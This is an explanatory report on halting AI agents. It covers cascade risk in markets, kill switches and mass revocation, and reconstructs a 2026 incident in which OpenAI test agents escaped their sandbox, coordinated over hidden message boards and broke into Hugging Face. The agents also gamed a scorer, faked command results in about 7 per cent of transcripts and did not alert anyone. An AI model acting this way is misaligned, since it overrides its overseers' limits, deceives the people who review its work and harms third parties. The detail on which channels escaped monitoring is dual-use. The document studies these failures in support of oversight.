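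The freeze and the loss limit don't depend on knowing whether a headline is true or somebody has hijacked an agent. They require a program outside the model that can block its orders, the same arrangement that NIST recommends for access decisions. US and EU rules already require brokers and algorithmic traders to set limits like these. Yet none of the 15 published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without consulting the model. A broker's credit limits would still apply to such an agent, but they would probably let it sell 300 shares that its owner holds.

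Revoking the agents' permissions one by one would usually be slower. If a broker refreshed its list of revoked agents two minutes after the headline, about half of the agents would already have sold. A token that remained valid for an hour would expire too late to help. Wang and Saxena describe revoking permissions before a cascade ends as an unsolved problem, and cite a survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked a kill switch or a procedure for reporting failures in their AI models. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost over 460 million dollars.

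The answer also depends on who governs the agents, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents and can stop them. Under federated governance, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, so a stock exchange or marketplace can halt everyone if the rules allow it. In open environments, such as the public internet, no one has the authority to halt everyone. If the joinery's agents were spreading an error to merchants and hauliers in an open environment, the joinery could stop its own agents but would have to persuade everyone else to stop theirs.

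For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that no monitoring during operation reduces the risk. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the monitor can act only after the agent has committed itself. This is true of a log that someone reads later, but a spending limit that blocks a payment before it leaves the account would count as prevention. Checks should therefore come before any action that can't be undone.

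### Can mass revocation start a cascade?

Stopping hundreds of agents at once is safe only if the market can function without them. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the frozen agents were mostly sellers, and the ordinary investors who bought the shares kept trading. In the 2010 flash crash, some of the firms whose programs shut themselves down had been buying. Each shutdown was prudent for the firm, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. The simulation gives some idea of how much losing buyers could affect prices. With half as many ordinary investors, the outside sale lowered the price by 18.4 per cent instead of 9.2, even without any AI agents.

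What happens to a stopped agent's assets also matters. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss instead of only stopping the agent. Under this rule, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of forced sales lowered the price enough to trigger the next. A company that revoked its agents' permissions and automatically closed all their positions could cause the same chain of sales.

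Outside finance, a mass revocation could interrupt deliveries and payments. Suppose a provider discovers a fault in the model behind 5,000 purchasing agents and revokes them all at once. Hauliers have already sent lorries for timber that nobody can now pay for, and the timber merchants' agents may respond to the lost orders by cancelling their purchases from sawmills. The provider could reduce the damage by first revoking only the permission to make new deals and letting agents complete or cancel existing ones under supervision. It could also revoke the agents in groups, but some faulty agents would then run for longer, so this would be a bad choice if an attacker controlled them. No study cited here has tested either approach, and both would require mandates that treat starting a deal and finishing one as separate permissions.

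## What investigators reconstructed about the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which requires each agent to use a particular software flaw to break into a practice target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found flaws in an internal software service that let them leave messages for each other and get online.

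Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the break-in and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), covers what the agents wrote and did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

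### From the first message to the public admission

| Date in July | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | An agent posts the first message on what becomes the main message board |
| 10 | Another agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shares them on the board |
| 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face in the early morning and run their own programs on its servers by the afternoon |
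| 12 | Many agents stop at about 01:30 UTC, for unknown reasons, and others continue |
| 13 | The remaining agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own research systems and set off an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence |
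| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had attacked it, but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Those records alone didn't show who was responsible, because the agents had used other people's accounts and worked partly from a hacked machine at a cloud company.

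The connection came from OpenAI's investigation of the alert on 19 July:

1. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run.
2. Evidence from an earlier run led them to an account at another company, where agents had been storing files.
3. Among those files they found Hugging Face credentials, so they contacted Hugging Face.
4. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack.
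5. Its own records also contained the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, since two attackers can find the same leaked password. The storage account and the server name made a coincidence very unlikely.

One clue came before the attack, on 10 July, when Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so its name in the records wouldn't necessarily have looked suspicious. OpenAI made the connection only because its agents later attacked OpenAI itself.

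### Warnings before the attack

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

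On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the old messages, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that its incident-response leaders didn't know about the message board or its significance at that time, although responders had identified the board a week earlier. Some employees had therefore seen the agents' traffic, but nobody was following it when the new board appeared.

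### Reconstructing 70,000 messages

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators pieced these together and counted more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

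Agents chose their own names on the board, so a name didn't prove who had written a message. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable author of six more. They achieved this only after OpenAI had supplied nearly all the transcripts. During their first two visits, they had at most 285 transcripts, which covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

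The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from an AI model's search of the transcripts. Many transcripts were far too long for anyone to read during the investigators' six days at OpenAI, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

This meant that one of the two models involved in the attack was also analysing it. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

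### How the agents divided the work

Investigators could see from the messages that agents gave each other jobs, and from the transcripts whether the recipients did them. One agent, whose name began with PHASEONE (OpenAI redacted the rest), sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some recipients passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that led back to PHASEONE. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

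Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to different "lanes". Of 533 agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent joined in. The agents also had words for pausing or vetoing a plan, but these worked inconsistently. One agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, received none and went ahead.

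All eleven of the main coordinators identified in the analysis had stopped by early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues describe the attack as winding down from then on. But OpenAI's timeline shows that the remaining agents collected more credentials that day and copied source code on 13 July. Removing the coordinators and many of the other agents reduced the activity but didn't end the break-in.

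### Were they looking for answers?

Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents in the attack wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Earlier accounts said the agents were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they wanted solutions from Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions.

Their explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, according to Greenblatt (2026). But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face, by submitting the flags they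 already had.

The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
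| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and roughly 30 by solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues had little time to check these labels, and they warn that the two motives overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt might also reveal how the scorer worked. The evidence supports their reading, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's is wrong for every agent.

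In the transcripts, one agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

### False entries in a genuine log

The two reports seem to disagree about whether agents falsified their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

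OpenAI may mean only that no agent changed a log entry after the system had saved it. The investigators also found no successful case of that up to 13 July. But the faked results were already false when the system recorded them, so even a tamper-evident log would have preserved them. The investigators recognised the fakes because the agents' preparations and reasoning were still in the transcripts. All the fakes they found were small tests, and they acknowledge they might have missed subtler ones.

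### Would agent IDs have shortened the search?

The agents built their own identity system. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages with private keys, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published public keys and signed 429 messages. The signatures let an agent confirm that an instruction came from the same sender as before, which helped the attackers by making the group easier to coordinate. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

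If Hugging Face had received instance IDs that named OpenAI, it could have called the company as soon as it noticed the intrusion. The call might have shortened the attack. It would probably have helped OpenAI even more, since OpenAI didn't begin stopping its ExploitGym runs until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing whose they were.

Getting the ID to Hugging Face would have been difficult. The agents used real customers' credentials and tried to get around its filters, so they had a strong reason to leave out an ID. OpenAI could have added IDs at an official exit from its network, but the agents didn't use one. Hugging Face could have refused visitors without an ID, but this would also have shut out ordinary programs that download models.

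Tying credentials to a private key, as DPoP does, looks more useful here. The agents started with credentials that people had left exposed online. OpenAI reports 14 such credentials, although Wijk and colleagues mention only two. Key-bound credentials could have blocked that route into Hugging Face, but would have helped less once the agents were inside and stealing keys from its servers.

Separate IDs would also have helped inside OpenAI, where many research programs shared one login to the internal service until early July. Individual logins could have revealed that agents from separate test runs were writing to the same place and saved the investigators much of the work of matching messages to transcripts.

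### Would live monitoring have raised an alarm?

This should have been much easier to detect than collusion in a market. Traders have legitimate reasons to exchange messages, but these agents had none, so almost any message between them was a reason to investigate. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. An alarm at that point would have given OpenAI about two days to stop the tests before the break-in.

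Monitoring only the approved channels would have missed all of this. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, but the agents were using a different channel, along with several smaller ones, some on outside services. Monitoring each agent's chain of thought avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the agent sends its messages.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which would matter in tests with tens of thousands of agents. The method would also become less reliable if agents learned to leave their plans out of their written reasoning.

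An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alert on 27 June led responders to the right test and message board, but the test continued. The decision to let it continue seems to have been a bigger problem than detection.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules address that decision. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff are on call at all hours for the most serious alerts and can end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is also working on a system to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

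OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring from internal coding agents to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to monitor every agent connected to tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. It has also restricted network access, and is adding detectors for unusual activity on its machines and a way to stop all tests of a given type at once. A new procedure will define which behaviour staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may order a shutdown.

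These are sensible responses to the failures in June and July. The 30-minute rule seems the most important because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. But several measures were still in development in August, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing whether they would work.

### What outsiders still want to know

The agreement also excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but judging by OpenAI's own report, the underlying behaviours were not. The report traces improvised message boards back to May. It also found that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the research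 model, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their tasks.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate such causes, according to The Decoder. They would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

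Such investigations currently depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data, but it set the dates they could examine and could redact their report. Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers could demand the records from before 26 June, the first date OpenAI let Wijk's team examine, and ask why the warnings in May had so little effect.

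Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and that the case would probably raise questions about liability. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".
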